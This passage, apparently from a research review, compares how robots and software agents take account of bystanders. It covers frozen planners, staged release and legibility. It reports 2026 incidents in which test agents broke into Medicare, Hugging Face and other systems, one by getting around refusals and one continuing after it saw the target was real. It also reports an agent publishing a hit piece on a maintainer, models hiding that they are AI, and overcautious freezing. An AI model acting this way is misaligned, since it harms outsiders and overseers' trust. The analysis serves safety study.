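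Shah and colleagues found some evidence that inferences about what to avoid are also more reliable. When their algorithm assumed that Alice had been in the room longer than she had, it still correctly inferred what the robot should not do, but it became worse at inferring what she wanted done.

A developer can also correct an agent's guess about what people prefer without ongoing reports from them. The developer could ask forty clinics once whether they prefer calls or forms, then apply the answer to every copy of the agent. No clinic would have to trace a particular call. Planning ahead therefore makes an agent less dependent on reports from the people it affects, but somebody still has to ask them occasionally.

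### Bystanders without a corner

The robot's problem is also smaller because hidden people can move only so fast. If the robot plans 3 seconds ahead and assumes a walking speed of 1.6 m/s, nobody more than 4.8 metres from its path can get in the way, and the planner can ignore the rest of the hospital. A software agent's effects have no comparable limit. A recipient can forward its email to anyone, and its edit to a shared record may mislead a person who reads it next year, so the agent cannot consider every person it might affect.

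An agent could start from the things it is about to use and consider who else might need them. A phone call to a clinic occupies a line, a receptionist and perhaps an appointment slot, so the people to consider are other callers, the receptionist, and patients who might want the slot. The agent can list these roles without identifying anybody. The same reasoning would have helped in the retail test in which a lookup hid a second matching customer. An agent that assumed there might be another match would have asked for a further identifier before changing the account.

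Designers can also narrow the list by limiting what the agent can do. The *Model Spec* requires the user and the assistant to share an understanding of which subgoals the assistant may pursue and which side effects are acceptable, and suggests recording the permitted tools, a maximum cost and a cutoff time. For example, an assistant that can hold only one appointment at a time can't tie up a second one that another patient needs.

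People also partly decide where to draw the boundary around a robot. Graubohm and colleagues use a walking pedestrian in their main example, and point out that children on bicycles or roller skates move faster. Their model also leaves out children who jump out from inside the parked cars. So robot designers don't cover everyone who might appear either, but they can say whom they have left out.

Listing roles works well for a phone call or a booking, where the agent uses a few things that identifiable groups depend on. It works less well for a public post or a change to widely used software, because nobody can list in advance who will rely on it.

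### Planners that stop altogether

Worst-case assumptions can rule out every action open to an agent. *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls this the freezing robot problem. In a complex enough crowd, the planner classifies every path forward as unsafe, so the robot stops or makes unnecessary manoeuvres even though a safe path usually exists. According to *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018), this can happen because cautious predictions for each nearby person together cover all the available space.

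Hidden people can have a similar effect. Graubohm and colleagues simulated a car passing about 33 centimetres from three parked camper vans on a narrow street with a 30 km/h speed limit.

| Assumption about hidden pedestrians | Lowest speed limit calculated | Time to drive the route |
|---|---|---|
| The planner ignores them | none | 16.8 seconds |
| They walk at 1.6 m/s, and the car reacts and brakes normally | 0.46 m/s | 29.1 seconds |
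| They sprint, and the car reacts slowly and brakes on ice | 0.0064 m/s | 76.0 seconds |

Even under the moderate assumptions, the car slowed to less than walking pace beside each van, and some collisions were still possible. The researchers conclude that developers shouldn't decide alone which risks are acceptable, and that one alternative is to change the street so that nobody can step out from a hidden spot right beside traffic.

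Software can freeze in the same way. *Be Considerate* includes a worst-case formula that replaces the average over guesses with the worst outcome that has any chance of occurring. Suppose a call to a clinic is worth 5 points to the user but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of delaying an emergency, which would lose 1,000 points. On average, the emergency counts for only 0.1 points, so the assistant makes the call. Under the worst-case formula, it counts for the full 1,000 however unlikely it is, so the assistant never phones anyone.

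The obvious remedy is to use averages for routine actions and keep worst-case reasoning for severe and irreversible ones. The *Model Spec* avoids the extreme of considering every possible scenario by referring only to plausible ones. Somebody still has to decide which scenarios are plausible, and Graubohm and colleagues want the public to take part in that kind of judgement.

Another remedy is for the robot to take account of how people in a crowd cooperate. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that a robot can freeze even if it predicts perfectly where each person will walk. When people approach shoulder to shoulder, their predicted paths leave no gap, although they would make room if the robot came closer. Trautman therefore built a planner that predicts how people and the robot will adjust to each other, and tested it against other planners over 488 runs in a university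 dining hall at busy times. At densities close to one person per square metre, it did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often, so excessive caution did not make the robot safer. In one run, a robot hit a wall while trying to get out of people's way.

In *Frozone*, Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues (2020) describe a robot that predicts where it would get stuck or obstruct people and avoids that area. They report over 80% less freezing in difficult scenarios.

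Trautman's remedy, which relies on people's cooperation, helps a software agent only with people who can respond to it. A receptionist can ask the assistant to ring back after lunch, so the assistant needn't treat every call as a possible disaster. But the callers on hold can't adjust to an assistant they don't know about. Relying on cooperation also shifts some of the work to bystanders, who already make way for many robots.

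Stopping is also less safe for a software agent than for a robot. Firoozi and colleagues count a stationary robot as safe because a person who walks into one is unlikely to be seriously hurt. But an assistant that stops after accepting two appointments leaves both booked. Under the *Model Spec*, the assistant should prepare for this before it does anything irreversible, in case it crashes or is ordered to stop. That could mean accepting a second slot only if the clinic's system will automatically release it when nobody confirms it.

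## How soon harm to outsiders is noticed, for robots and for software agents

All four views assume that people find out about a robot's effects on bystanders sooner than about a software agent's. Real incidents allow a partial test of this assumption if five dates are kept separate: when the effect happened, when anybody first noticed it, when the developer knew its machine was responsible, when the developer told the people affected, and when somebody corrected the machine.

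### Robots whose effects people noticed at once

In October 2019 Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student at the University of Pittsburgh who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy street when she found a delivery robot standing on the ramp up to the pavement. She wrote in CityLab the next month that the lights changed while she was still in the road, and she had to get her chair up the kerb beside the ramp. The university paused its trial of the robots soon after she described the encounter online. The robot did harm by standing still, although planners like the one by Firoozi and colleagues treat a stationary robot as safe.

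Fire crews in San Francisco had to wait much longer for a remedy. One night in April 2022, a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, blocked a fire engine that needed the oncoming lane to get round a double-parked rubbish lorry. In August 2023 the city's fire chief told regulators that her department had logged 55 cases of driverless cars interfering with its work that year. The regulators still voted to let Cruise and its competitor Waymo expand. A week later a Cruise car and a fire engine collided, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles asked Cruise to halve its fleet. That was 16 months after the first obstruction, although firefighters had noticed each one immediately and could tell whose car it was.

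The noise from Waymo's parked cars is closer to the second view. In the summer of 2024 the company began using a car park beside blocks of flats in San Francisco. Its cars honked when another car reversed too close, which helped prevent minor collisions in traffic. In the car park they honked at each other, sometimes at four in the morning. Waymo said it hadn't expected this to happen so often in its own car parks, and it changed the software in August, a few weeks after the noise began. Each car had correctly detected the car in front of it, but its software didn't take into account the people trying to sleep upstairs.

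The most serious case shows that a robot can also fail to detect a person it is touching. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which also hit her. The car's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car pulled over, dragging her about six metres. Cruise employees knew about the dragging by the next morning. The Department of Motor Vehicles said it didn't receive footage of the dragging for another ten days, while Cruise said it had shown officials the full video the day after the crash. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days after the crash.

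In all four cases, people on the spot noticed the effect within seconds or hours and could find out whose machine had caused it. The robots' own sensors contributed very little to this. The robots' advantage was that bystanders could see or hear them, which matters at least as much as a robot's ability to see bystanders. Even so, the remedies took anywhere from days to more than a year.

### Three breaches by agents under test

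In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the best-documented software cases, in which agents had entered other organisations' systems during training or testing. In each case the developer was also the user, because it had set the tasks.

| Case | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia's Medicare statistics service | 19 June 2026, Australian time | OpenAI, reviewing old runs | By 12 August | 10 September |
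| Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Three organisations entered by Claude models | April onwards | Anthropic, as far as is known | 24 July | 27 July, but it was still trying to reach one of them |

The Medicare case began when OpenAI asked an experimental model to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victorian communities. According to the company's statement, relayed in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model was supposed to use published statistics. When it had trouble finding them, it gained unauthorised access to the service and retrieved internal files. OpenAI reports no evidence that anyone's medical records were accessed.

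The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) dates the access to 18 June, presumably because it was still the 18th in the United States. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a fuller timeline from emails and text messages tabled in Australia's parliament:

1. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened.
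2. The company emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, 29 days later. It used an address meant for security tips from the public.
3. Staff at the agency first saw the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of that inbox.
4. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, five days after the email arrived.
5. The prime minister's office and the country's main cyber security officials learned of the incident nine days after the email.

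More than a third of the 83 days between the breach and the email therefore came after OpenAI had recorded the incident. Better perception by the agent would not have shortened that part of the delay. According to The Straits Times, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney that the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information".

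The first notice was also wrong or incomplete on one point. The September email reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published later, on 28 September, lists credentials among the things the model retrieved. Anyone at the agency who relied on the email alone might have seen no need to replace passwords or keys.

The agent did receive signs that it should stop. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, quote Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that blocks had come back with a "no" and that the agent had found a way around them. An automatic refusal is less informative than a person's objection, since software rejects requests for many trivial reasons. But these refusals reached the agent while it was still working. They evidently did not alert anyone at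 the agency, and Albanese said the investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach.

Hugging Face, the affected party, was the first to notice the intrusion. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that the company's own monitoring flagged the intrusion earlier that week. Staff worked out that autonomous agents were responsible but did not know which model powered them. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the incident had affected OpenAI's data.

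According to OpenAI's technical report, an internal alert on 19 July led the company's staff to files in which its agents had stored Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the same credentials during its own investigation, and had also found the address of an OpenAI system. The companies compared records and made the connection on 20 July, at most nine days after the compromise began. The gap between effects and logs that Chocron and colleagues describe closed quickly in this case because both companies had security teams that were already investigating, which a clinic with an unused appointment does not have.

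OpenAI had also received earlier warnings. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents' activity inside the company's research systems, and on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. On 5 July another alert led responders to a compromised internal service, which they took offline. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped how much the agents were communicating with one another. These alerts show that the right company can receive warnings and still change too little in response. They came before the attack on Hugging Face, so they don't show how long harm to an outsider went unnoticed.

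Anthropic discovered its incidents only because it went looking for them. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 evaluation runs in response to OpenAI's disclosure, and that the earliest incidents dated to April. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest had therefore gone unrecognised for 12 to 16 weeks, although the evidence was in the company's own transcripts. The transcripts are good evidence for the third view's claim that software records a great deal, but somebody at Anthropic had to read them before anybody could report the effects.

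Two of the three organisations had not detected the activity, according to IntelliNews' *Anthropic says Claude AI models breached three companies during cyber tests*. People in San Francisco could hear the Waymo horns themselves, but these two organisations might never have learned of the breaches if Anthropic had not told them. Of all these cases, theirs most strongly supports the claim that harm from software agents is harder to see.

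The three cases are not independent measurements, though. OpenAI started the review that found the Medicare breach after the Hugging Face incident, and Anthropic started its own review after OpenAI's disclosure. Without the attack on Hugging Face, the other two cases might still be unknown.

Robot companies can also be slow to disclose harm, as the dispute over Cruise's footage showed, and disclosure can improve quickly. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare activity and paged staff for urgent review. The News' *OpenAI admits ‘not good enough’ response to Australia government hacks* reports that the new measures let the company alert the government of New South Wales to another incident within 48 hours. However, this kind of monitoring is designed to detect behaviour that resembles an intrusion, and an assistant phoning a clinic on a busy morning would appear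 to be doing its job.

### Recognising that somebody is there

Two models in Anthropic's incidents inferred that they were dealing with a real organisation, which is the kind of inference that the fourth view relies on. IntelliNews reports that Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the system was real. An internal research model stopped once it had concluded that its target was genuine. These are single runs under different conditions, so they can't show which model is generally more careful, but they do show that an agent can work out that outsiders are affected and still carry on.

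A dispute in February 2026 is another test of the same point, this time with a bystander who could speak for himself. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026) describes how an account that appeared to run on OpenClaw, the agent software that Shapira and colleagues tested, submitted a minor change to the code. Shambaugh closed the request. According to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*, the task was open only to human contributors.

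The agent replied with a link to a blog post about Shambaugh. He wrote that closing the request was routine and that the agent responded with "an angry hit piece disparaging my character" (quoted by jmason.ie, 2026). 404 Media's *Ars Technica pulls article with AI fabricated quotes about AI generated article* reproduces part of the post, in which the agent complained that he had closed the request because he had decided AI agents weren't welcome, and accused him of gatekeeping.

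This agent had the information that is essential according to the first view. The person affected had responded directly in the same conversation, and the post shows that the agent connected his decision with its own status as an AI, so the first three steps from an effect to a change in behaviour were complete. The agent then used what it had learned against him. When the robot arm that helped people build a bench detected a possible objection, it paused and asked a question, because its designers had decided in advance how it should respond to objections. Information about a bystander's reaction makes an agent considerate only if something in its training or instructions gives that reaction the right kind of weight.

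The objection did not settle the agent down right away, either. jmason.ie reports that it went on a "posting spree" about the episode. In *Misaligned PRs*, the blogger Matt writes that it later apologised, and mentions a worry that people may be posing as bots. 404 Media likewise calls the account an "alleged" AI agent, and notes that a social network for agents had contained a lot of human activity presented as AI behaviour. If a person wrote the post or told the agent to write it, the episode is evidence about that person. Even if no one did, it is one case, and it became famous because it was so unusual. It shows that reading an objection is not always enough, but not how often agents respond badly to one.

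Shambaugh also worried about the post's effects beyond the conversation. Somebody who searched for his name and found it would probably be confused, he wrote, but might ask him about it or look up the original exchange. He was less sure what another agent would do with it. An employer's screening software, for instance, might count the accusation against him without his ever learning of it. So although he noticed the post immediately, some of its effects could occur later and elsewhere.

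The news site Ars Technica then published an article about the dispute with quotations that Shambaugh had never given. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, he guessed that the writers had used a chatbot that couldn't open his blog and produced plausible quotations instead. The site later admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations and withdrew the article. Shambaugh could get this error corrected because he recognised at once that the words weren't his, and because a named publisher was responsible for them. It is much less clear whom he could have asked to withdraw the agent's post.

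### Harms that nobody goes looking for

Breaches of a health service or a technology company are a poor guide to how soon anyone notices a wasted call or a lost place in a queue, because such breaches attract forensic specialists, journalists and parliamentary inquiries. A note by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber security agency, describes a more ordinary case, in which an AI assistant booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and could not reverse the change.

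The customer who lost a place on the gym's waiting list was a bystander, and the loss was small but real. Someone in that position would probably blame a fault in the booking system or assume that the class had filled up. The gym would have to compare its records with the assistant's actions to find the real cause. Australia's national broadcaster happened to report this case, but we can't tell how many similar ones have gone unreported.

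Delays measured only from known cases also come out too short. Suppose that 1,000 small harms all happened three months ago. Each has the same chance of coming to light on any given day, and the average wait is 12 months. The share that has come to light by now is:

1 − e^(−3/12) ≈ 0.22

Suppose 1,000 harms occurred three months ago and take a year, on average, to surface. About 220 would be known by now, and they would have taken about six weeks on average, because none could have taken longer than three months. An average of the known cases would be too short, since it leaves out the 780 harms that have not yet surfaced.

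The table of breaches has this bias because its longest delays come from searches the two companies made in July and August 2026. OpenAI is now reviewing activity back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times, and could find older breaches with much longer delays. The robot cases are also biased, because they became known through complaints from people who were blocked, injured or kept awake. If a wheelchair user waits a minute for a robot to move and doesn't complain, the incident does not appear in the public record.

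Academic research does little to fill this gap because it concentrates on other topics. Chen and colleagues reviewed 58 studies published from 2022 to September 2026 and identified 118 distinct risks. Some risks involved more than one kind of person, so they made 123 role assignments.

| Role | Number | How the review classes it |
|---|---|---|
| People who use the same assistant together | 56 | Direct |
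| People who receive messages from an assistant or deal with it | 41 | Direct |
| Members of a group that shares an assistant or its infrastructure | 3 | Direct |
| People nearby whom the assistant senses, or who are exposed to what it says or does | 15 | Indirect |
| People who appear in the user's emails, files or other information | 8 | Indirect |

Only 23 of the 123 assignments (19%) were indirect, but that share depends on how the 41 recipients are classified. Most of them neither use the assistant nor give it a task, so they are closer to bystanders than to users. Counting them as indirect would raise the share to 64 of 123 (52%). On that definition, researchers have not neglected bystanders as a whole.

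The larger category within the indirect group, though, consists mainly of people whom a microphone or camera can pick up, or who are close enough to hear the assistant. An assistant has the best chance of detecting these bystanders. Only eight assignments concerned people who appeared solely in information, such as a friend mentioned in an email.

Chen and colleagues' selection method may have contributed to this pattern. They required each study to show a traceable connection between an assistant's involvement with several people and an observed or expected consequence. Of the 237 papers from their database search that they considered for full reading, they excluded 65 for lacking this connection. The rule is sensible for a review of risks, but studies of harms that are hard to trace are less likely to meet it. Their search terms included "bystander" and "non-user", but nothing about queues,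 congestion or the combined effect of many assistants, so the search could easily have missed a study of crowded phone lines.

These counts measure how much researchers have studied each harm, not how common it is. Shared assistants, for example, are easier to study because everyone involved can come to the laboratory.

### Data that would settle the comparison

A fair comparison would include tasks that nobody complained about. Researchers could draw a random sample of completed tasks from the logs of delivery robots and software agents, then check how each task affected outsiders. For a robot, they might ask ward staff and review corridor video. For an assistant that books appointments, they would examine the clinic's diary and phone system. They would need to compare harms of similar size, such as ten lost minutes for a stranger, because people notice a collision sooner than a short wait,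 whatever caused it.

For each effect they would record the same dates as in the cases above, and keep the effects that nobody had noticed by the end of the study. Medical researchers have a standard method for such incomplete records. They divide the study into periods, work out for each period the share of cases that remained unnoticed, and multiply these shares together:

Share still unnoticed = (1 − noticed in period 1 / followed in period 1) × (1 − noticed in period 2 / followed in period 2) × …

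Suppose the researchers follow 100 unreleased appointments and clinics notice 20 in the first week. Some clinics then delete their old records, which removes another 40 appointments from the study. Clinics notice 10 of the remaining 40 in the second week. The estimated share still unnoticed is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60%. Counting 30 noticed out of 100 would give 70%, but that would treat the 40 lost appointments as if they had been followed for the full two weeks without being noticed. The calculation assumes that those 40 were as noticeable as the others.

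Random sampling would require many tasks if harms are rare. At one harm in 1,000 tasks, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none, and a study would need about 50,000 tasks to find 50 harms. Planting small errors, as researchers did with the coffee robot, would require fewer tasks. With a clinic's consent, researchers could have a test assistant keep a spare appointment instead of releasing it, and measure how long somebody takes to notice the error, trace it and reach the developer. They could likewise have a robot stop in an agreed doorway where it endangers nobody. Staff would have to know that such tests might happen, which could make them more watchful than usual, but this would apply to tests of both robots and software agents.

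Neither approach would capture the queue at the front desk, since no single task caused it. A developer would have to limit how many calls its assistants make in some randomly chosen weeks, and clinics would have to supply their waiting times for every week. The difference in waiting times between those weeks and the others would show how much of the wait the assistants caused, even if no caller ever suspected them.

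The same experiments could help decide between the first and third views. Half the clinics, chosen at random, could receive bookings labelled with the assistant's name, a task code and a contact that answers. If those clinics caught planted errors about as quickly as hospital staff catch a robot's errors, the agent's inability to see people would matter much less than the first view implies. If the slots still went unused and nobody noticed, a reporting channel would not be enough, and the assistant would have to avoid holding slots it won't use.

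## Which design rules from robotics still work when the people affected are out of sight

Developers are already releasing assistants, so they need rules that are likely to work before such experiments are done. Five rules recur in robotics: a robot should consider other people's inconvenience when it plans, slow down where the view is blocked, make its intentions easy to read, and give way when someone objects, and its developers should test it with the people affected. All five depend on information that a robot gets by being in the same place as its bystanders. A rule works for software only if the software can get that information another way.

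### Pricing other people's inconvenience

A robot's planner can penalize routes that pass close behind a nurse because the robot's sensors have detected her. Most of a software assistant's bystanders are remote, so its developer has to set penalties by role instead. The developer might set a fixed penalty for each minute of a receptionist's time the assistant uses, and for each hour it holds an appointment slot its user won't take.

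The most direct test of whether agents respond to such penalties is *HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026), in which nine language models steered tractors around a simulated farm. When something blocked the route, the software stopped the tractor and had the model choose between driving over the obstacle and going round it, which usually used 2 units of fuel from a supply of about 200. Hitting a rock lost 10 units of fuel and dented the tractor, while driving over an animal did neither. All nine models avoided almost every rock, but their treatment of animals depended on the instructions. When told that the crew's score would include its morality, with no definition of the word, five of the six models that reason before answering had kill rates under 6%. Without that line, all six had rates above 84%.

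The moral instruction was also fragile. Adding four lines about how the tractor drives raised the kill rate from 3% to 18% for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 4% to 39% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while filler of the same length made no difference. A developer would therefore do better to build a penalty into the code that decides how many clinics to contact than to ask the model to be considerate. This needn't ruin the task, since the model that harvested best killed only three animals. But every prompt named the animal in the way and what would be lost by avoiding it, so the benchmark gives no evidence about how agents treat bystanders the prompt doesn't mention.

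Enquiries from many copies of an agent also add up, so the right penalty for each one depends on how busy the clinic's desk is, which only the clinic can report. A penalty works better for an appointment slot that an agent holds but doesn't release, because the harm to another patient depends much less on what other copies are doing.

### Slowing down where the view is blocked

A robot near a blind corner moves slowly enough to stop if somebody appears. A single copy of a software agent is in a similar position when a lookup returns one customer but another may also match. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* tested a lookup that also took the user's street and checked it on the server. With this lookup, agents completed about as many tasks as when only one customer matched. They could not change the wrong account or leak the other customer's data as long as the user was truthful. Anyone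 who knew the street could still pass this check, so a real service would also have to verify the user's identity.

For a whole fleet, the counterpart of slowing down is staged release. The operator gives a new version to a few users, waits to see whether anything goes wrong, and then widens access in steps. The robot's speed limit has a rough equivalent:

Contacts per day ≤ harms the operator will accept / (harm rate × days needed to notice and stop)

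Suppose an operator fears that 1.5% of contacts could harm somebody, and wants to stop before more than 20 people are harmed. If the operator needs ten days to notice a problem and withdraw the version, it should allow at most 20 / (0.015 × 10), or about 133 contacts a day. If clinics reported problems quickly enough to cut that time to two days, it could allow about 667. Similarly, a robot can safely move faster if its reaction time is shorter.

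A robot that has gone around a corner can see whether anyone is there, but an operator that hears no complaints after the first stage of a software agent's release can't tell whether nobody was harmed or nobody reported it. Suppose that 10,000 contacts produce no complaints. If the true complaint rate is p, the chance of no complaints is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/10,000. So the operator can be 95% confident that the complaint rate is below about 0.03%. To get the harm rate, it must divide by the share of harmed people who complain. If that share is 2%, the harm rate could still be 0.03% / 0.02 = 1.5%, or 150 people in those 10,000 contacts.

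Medical research gives an idea of how realistic 2% is. In *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011) checked 498 injuries caused by care that physicians had found in patient records from 14 Dutch hospitals. Only 18 (3.6%) appeared in any complaint, legal claim or staff incident report. People complain more often about harm they have noticed. In *Doctors are to blame for perceived medical adverse events*, a population survey from Tromsø in Norway, about 28% of those who believed they had experienced an adverse event had complained orally and about 11% in writing.

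| Share of harmed people whose harm gets reported | Highest harm rate consistent with no complaints in 10,000 contacts |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.03% |
| 28% (oral complaints, Norwegian survey) | 0.11% |
| 11% (written complaints, Norwegian survey) | 0.27% |
| 3.6% (any of four systems, Dutch hospitals) | 0.83% |
| 2% (assumed) | 1.5% |

For harm that people never notice, such as a lost slot, even 2% is too high.

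The operator would learn more by checking for harm than by waiting for reports. If it picked 200 contacts at random, checked each with the clinic and found no harm, the same calculation would put the harm rate below 3/200, or 1.5%. If the checks catch every harm, 200 of them provide as much evidence as receiving no reports after 10,000 contacts.

Releasing an assistant to a small share of users everywhere also hides aggregate effects. If a full release would add four enquiries an hour to a desk that already receives 15, a 5% release adds 0.2. The average time then rises only from 12 minutes to 12.5, although a full release would raise it to an hour. Releasing the assistant to all users in one town first would reveal the problem without affecting clinics elsewhere.

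### Making intentions readable

People near a robot need to work out what it is about to do. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) found in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* that moving as people expect can conflict with making the robot's purpose clear. Motion is *predictable* if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and *legible* if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently. When a robot reaches for one of two bottles standing close together, the predictable path is a straight line, which leaves the choice unclear until late, while a legible path bends away from the other bottle at the start.

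Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give legibility a score between 0 and 1:

Legibility = ∫ P(true goal | path up to t) × f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

P is the probability an observer gives the true goal at time t, and f(t) is a weight that is larger early in the movement. The robot estimates P by assuming that people expect efficient motion, so they consider a goal more likely when the path so far would be a good way to reach it.

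As an invented example, suppose an observer of the straight reach thinks the correct bottle is 50%, 55%, 70% and then 95% likely to be the target at four successive moments, which have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1. The score is (4 × 0.50 + 3 × 0.55 + 2 × 0.70 + 1 × 0.95) / 10, or 0.60. If the curved reach gives 70%, 85%, 95% and 99%, the score is 0.82. Both observers end up nearly certain, but the one watching the curved reach has more time to move out of the way.

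In Dragan and Srinivasa's experiments, people watching legible movements guessed the goal sooner and more accurately, although the effect was small. Exaggerating the movement helped only up to a point. When the path bent too far, people were less confident halfway through, and more of them believed the robot was heading for neither target.

A robot can also announce itself. Francis and colleagues compare this to restaurant staff calling "corner" before they walk round one. A software agent can do the same by opening its message with what it is, whom it acts for and how to reply. The assistant might begin by telling the receptionist that it is an automated caller acting for a patient who wants the earliest knee appointment, and that saying "stop" will end the call. Like the curved reach, this helps most at the start, before she has spent three minutes on a caller she would have turned away.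 A long legal notice might confuse her about the purpose of the call, as the exaggerated path confused people about the robot's goal.

Models can't yet be trusted to disclose unaided that they are AI. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) asked six models in text, in 20 ways, whether they were AI or human. When their instructions were neutral, most models said they were AI nearly every time. When the instructions gave them a human persona, such as a 20-year-old called Jane, most did so less than half the time. When the instructions told them to hide it, every model disclosed less than 1.5% of the time. Adding a line that told the models always to disclose when asked still left the rate below 25%. The models included GPT-4o and others that developers have since replaced, so newer ones may do better. The test also covered only direct questions, which a busy receptionist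 may not think to ask.

An operator could have its calling software play the opening statement, so that disclosure doesn't depend on the model. Gausen and colleagues favour training the model to disclose, because a business that builds on the model can remove a notice from the surrounding software. An assistant could use both methods, since they protect against different failures.

Legibility only helps people who can observe the agent. Callers on hold don't hear the opening statement it makes to the receptionist. A label on the booking would reach more people, because clinic staff could read it days after the agent had finished. It needs a signature that the clinic can check, because a forged identity would prevent the people affected from finding out which system they are dealing with, as *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) points out. The label needn't name the account holder, since *The Agentic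 Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) suggests that an agent could prove somebody had authorised it without saying who.

### Giving way when someone objects

NAVER LABS Europe's *Socially Aware Robot Navigation* describes how delivery robots and people settle who goes first at a lift. To give way, a robot rolls slowly backwards with pulsing blue lights, which most participants understood and considered polite. To claim priority, it moves forward with an alert sound. Participants found this faster but more aggressive, and acceptable only in urgent cases. They also saw signals where none were intended. When the robot paused for safety, some thought it was letting them go first, and went. A robot that gives the wrong signal can therefore detect the person's response and adapt within seconds.

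An objection to a software agent often reaches the wrong place or arrives too late. A clinic receptionist can tell one copy of the agent to stop, but another copy may call the next day. The operator could prevent this by keeping a list of clinics that have objected and having every copy check it before making contact. Clinics could also publish a refusal in advance, as websites already do with robots.txt, a file that lists the pages automated programs should leave alone.

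Published refusals, such as a website's robots.txt file, often fail to stop agents that carry out tasks for users. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues examined, six come with an explicit statement that their crawlers respect robots.txt. Perplexity argues that the file shouldn't apply to its assistant, because it works just like a human assistant when it fetches a page for somebody. The documentation for 20 of the 30 agents describes a way to pause or stop them, but these controls are for users. No published test appears to measure whether agents stop when an outsider objects.

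Perplexity's argument has some merit in the clinic's case. A patient who can't use a phone may depend on a software assistant to call, and a clinic that refuses every automated call would shut that patient out. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* proposes that platforms disclose which agents they block and why. A clinic could do the same and offer another way to book.

An agent that obeyed strangers would also be dangerous to its user. In the study by Shapira and colleagues, an agent disabled its owner's email because someone else had asked it to delete a message. An agent should therefore give way by ending the contact, not by doing whatever the objector asks. If the assistant has already accepted a slot its user won't take, it should release that slot before it stops.

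### Testing with the people affected

The trial by Sisbot and colleagues showed why roboticists test their designs with people. The researchers had expected most volunteers to prefer that the robot approach from the front, but few did. The developer of an assistant can test it with receptionists just as easily, but not with the patients who would have taken a slot that now looks full. A few people in a test room also can't reproduce the load from thousands of copies of the assistant, so clinics would have to take part in the test and supply waiting times and booking records.

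The user should take part too. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) compared agents that negotiated with and without their user in the conversation, over 11,200 runs of seven games with eight models. Agents with a user present took firmer positions and won payouts 13.7% higher on average. They also became more misaligned towards both the other party and their own user. This happened even when the user only repeated the same neutral message. A test in which receptionists talk to an assistant without its user could therefore make it seem more considerate than it would be with an anxious patient in the conversation. These were negotiation games, so somebody would have to check whether the effect also appears when an assistant asks for an appointment.

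| Rule | What a robot relies on | What weakens the rule in software | Possible replacement | Evidence that the replacement works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price inconvenience | The positions of people nearby | Effects are remote and aggregated | Prices for roles, adjusted to each clinic's load | Models respected an explicit price in a farm simulation; untested for people they can't detect |
| Slow down | Sensors that soon show whether anyone is there | Effects are delayed and not fed back | Extra checks before changing a record; release town by town, with random follow-up | Good for the record check; the value of staged release depends on the follow-up |
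| Make intentions readable | Somebody watching | Effects are remote and delayed | An opening statement and a signed label on each booking | Most models disclosed under neutral instructions, but other instructions suppressed it |
| Give way | An objection that arrives while the robot is acting | Objections are not fed back, or come too late | A stop word and a list of refusals that all copies check | Poor; agents often ignore similar refusals on the web |
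| Test with those affected | People who can attend a trial | Effects are remote and aggregated | Clinics as partners, with the user present in some tests | Indirect; a user's presence changed how agents negotiated |

### The clinic assistant redesigned

Suppose the user with a bad knee asks for the earliest appointment again. One copy, without help from any other party, can do the following:

1. Before it phones anyone, it considers who else needs the line and the slot, and decides to hold only one appointment at a time.
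2. It opens each call with its short statement and asks for the appointment.
3. If the receptionist objects or seems confused, it asks once whether to continue, and ends the call if she declines.
4. When it finds a better slot, it releases the old one and checks that the clinic's system has confirmed the release.
5. It gives its user a list of every booking it made, including the ones it cancelled.

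This would usually prevent the unreleased slot and spare the receptionist some trouble. It would do little for the callers on hold, because the copy has no information about how many other copies there are.

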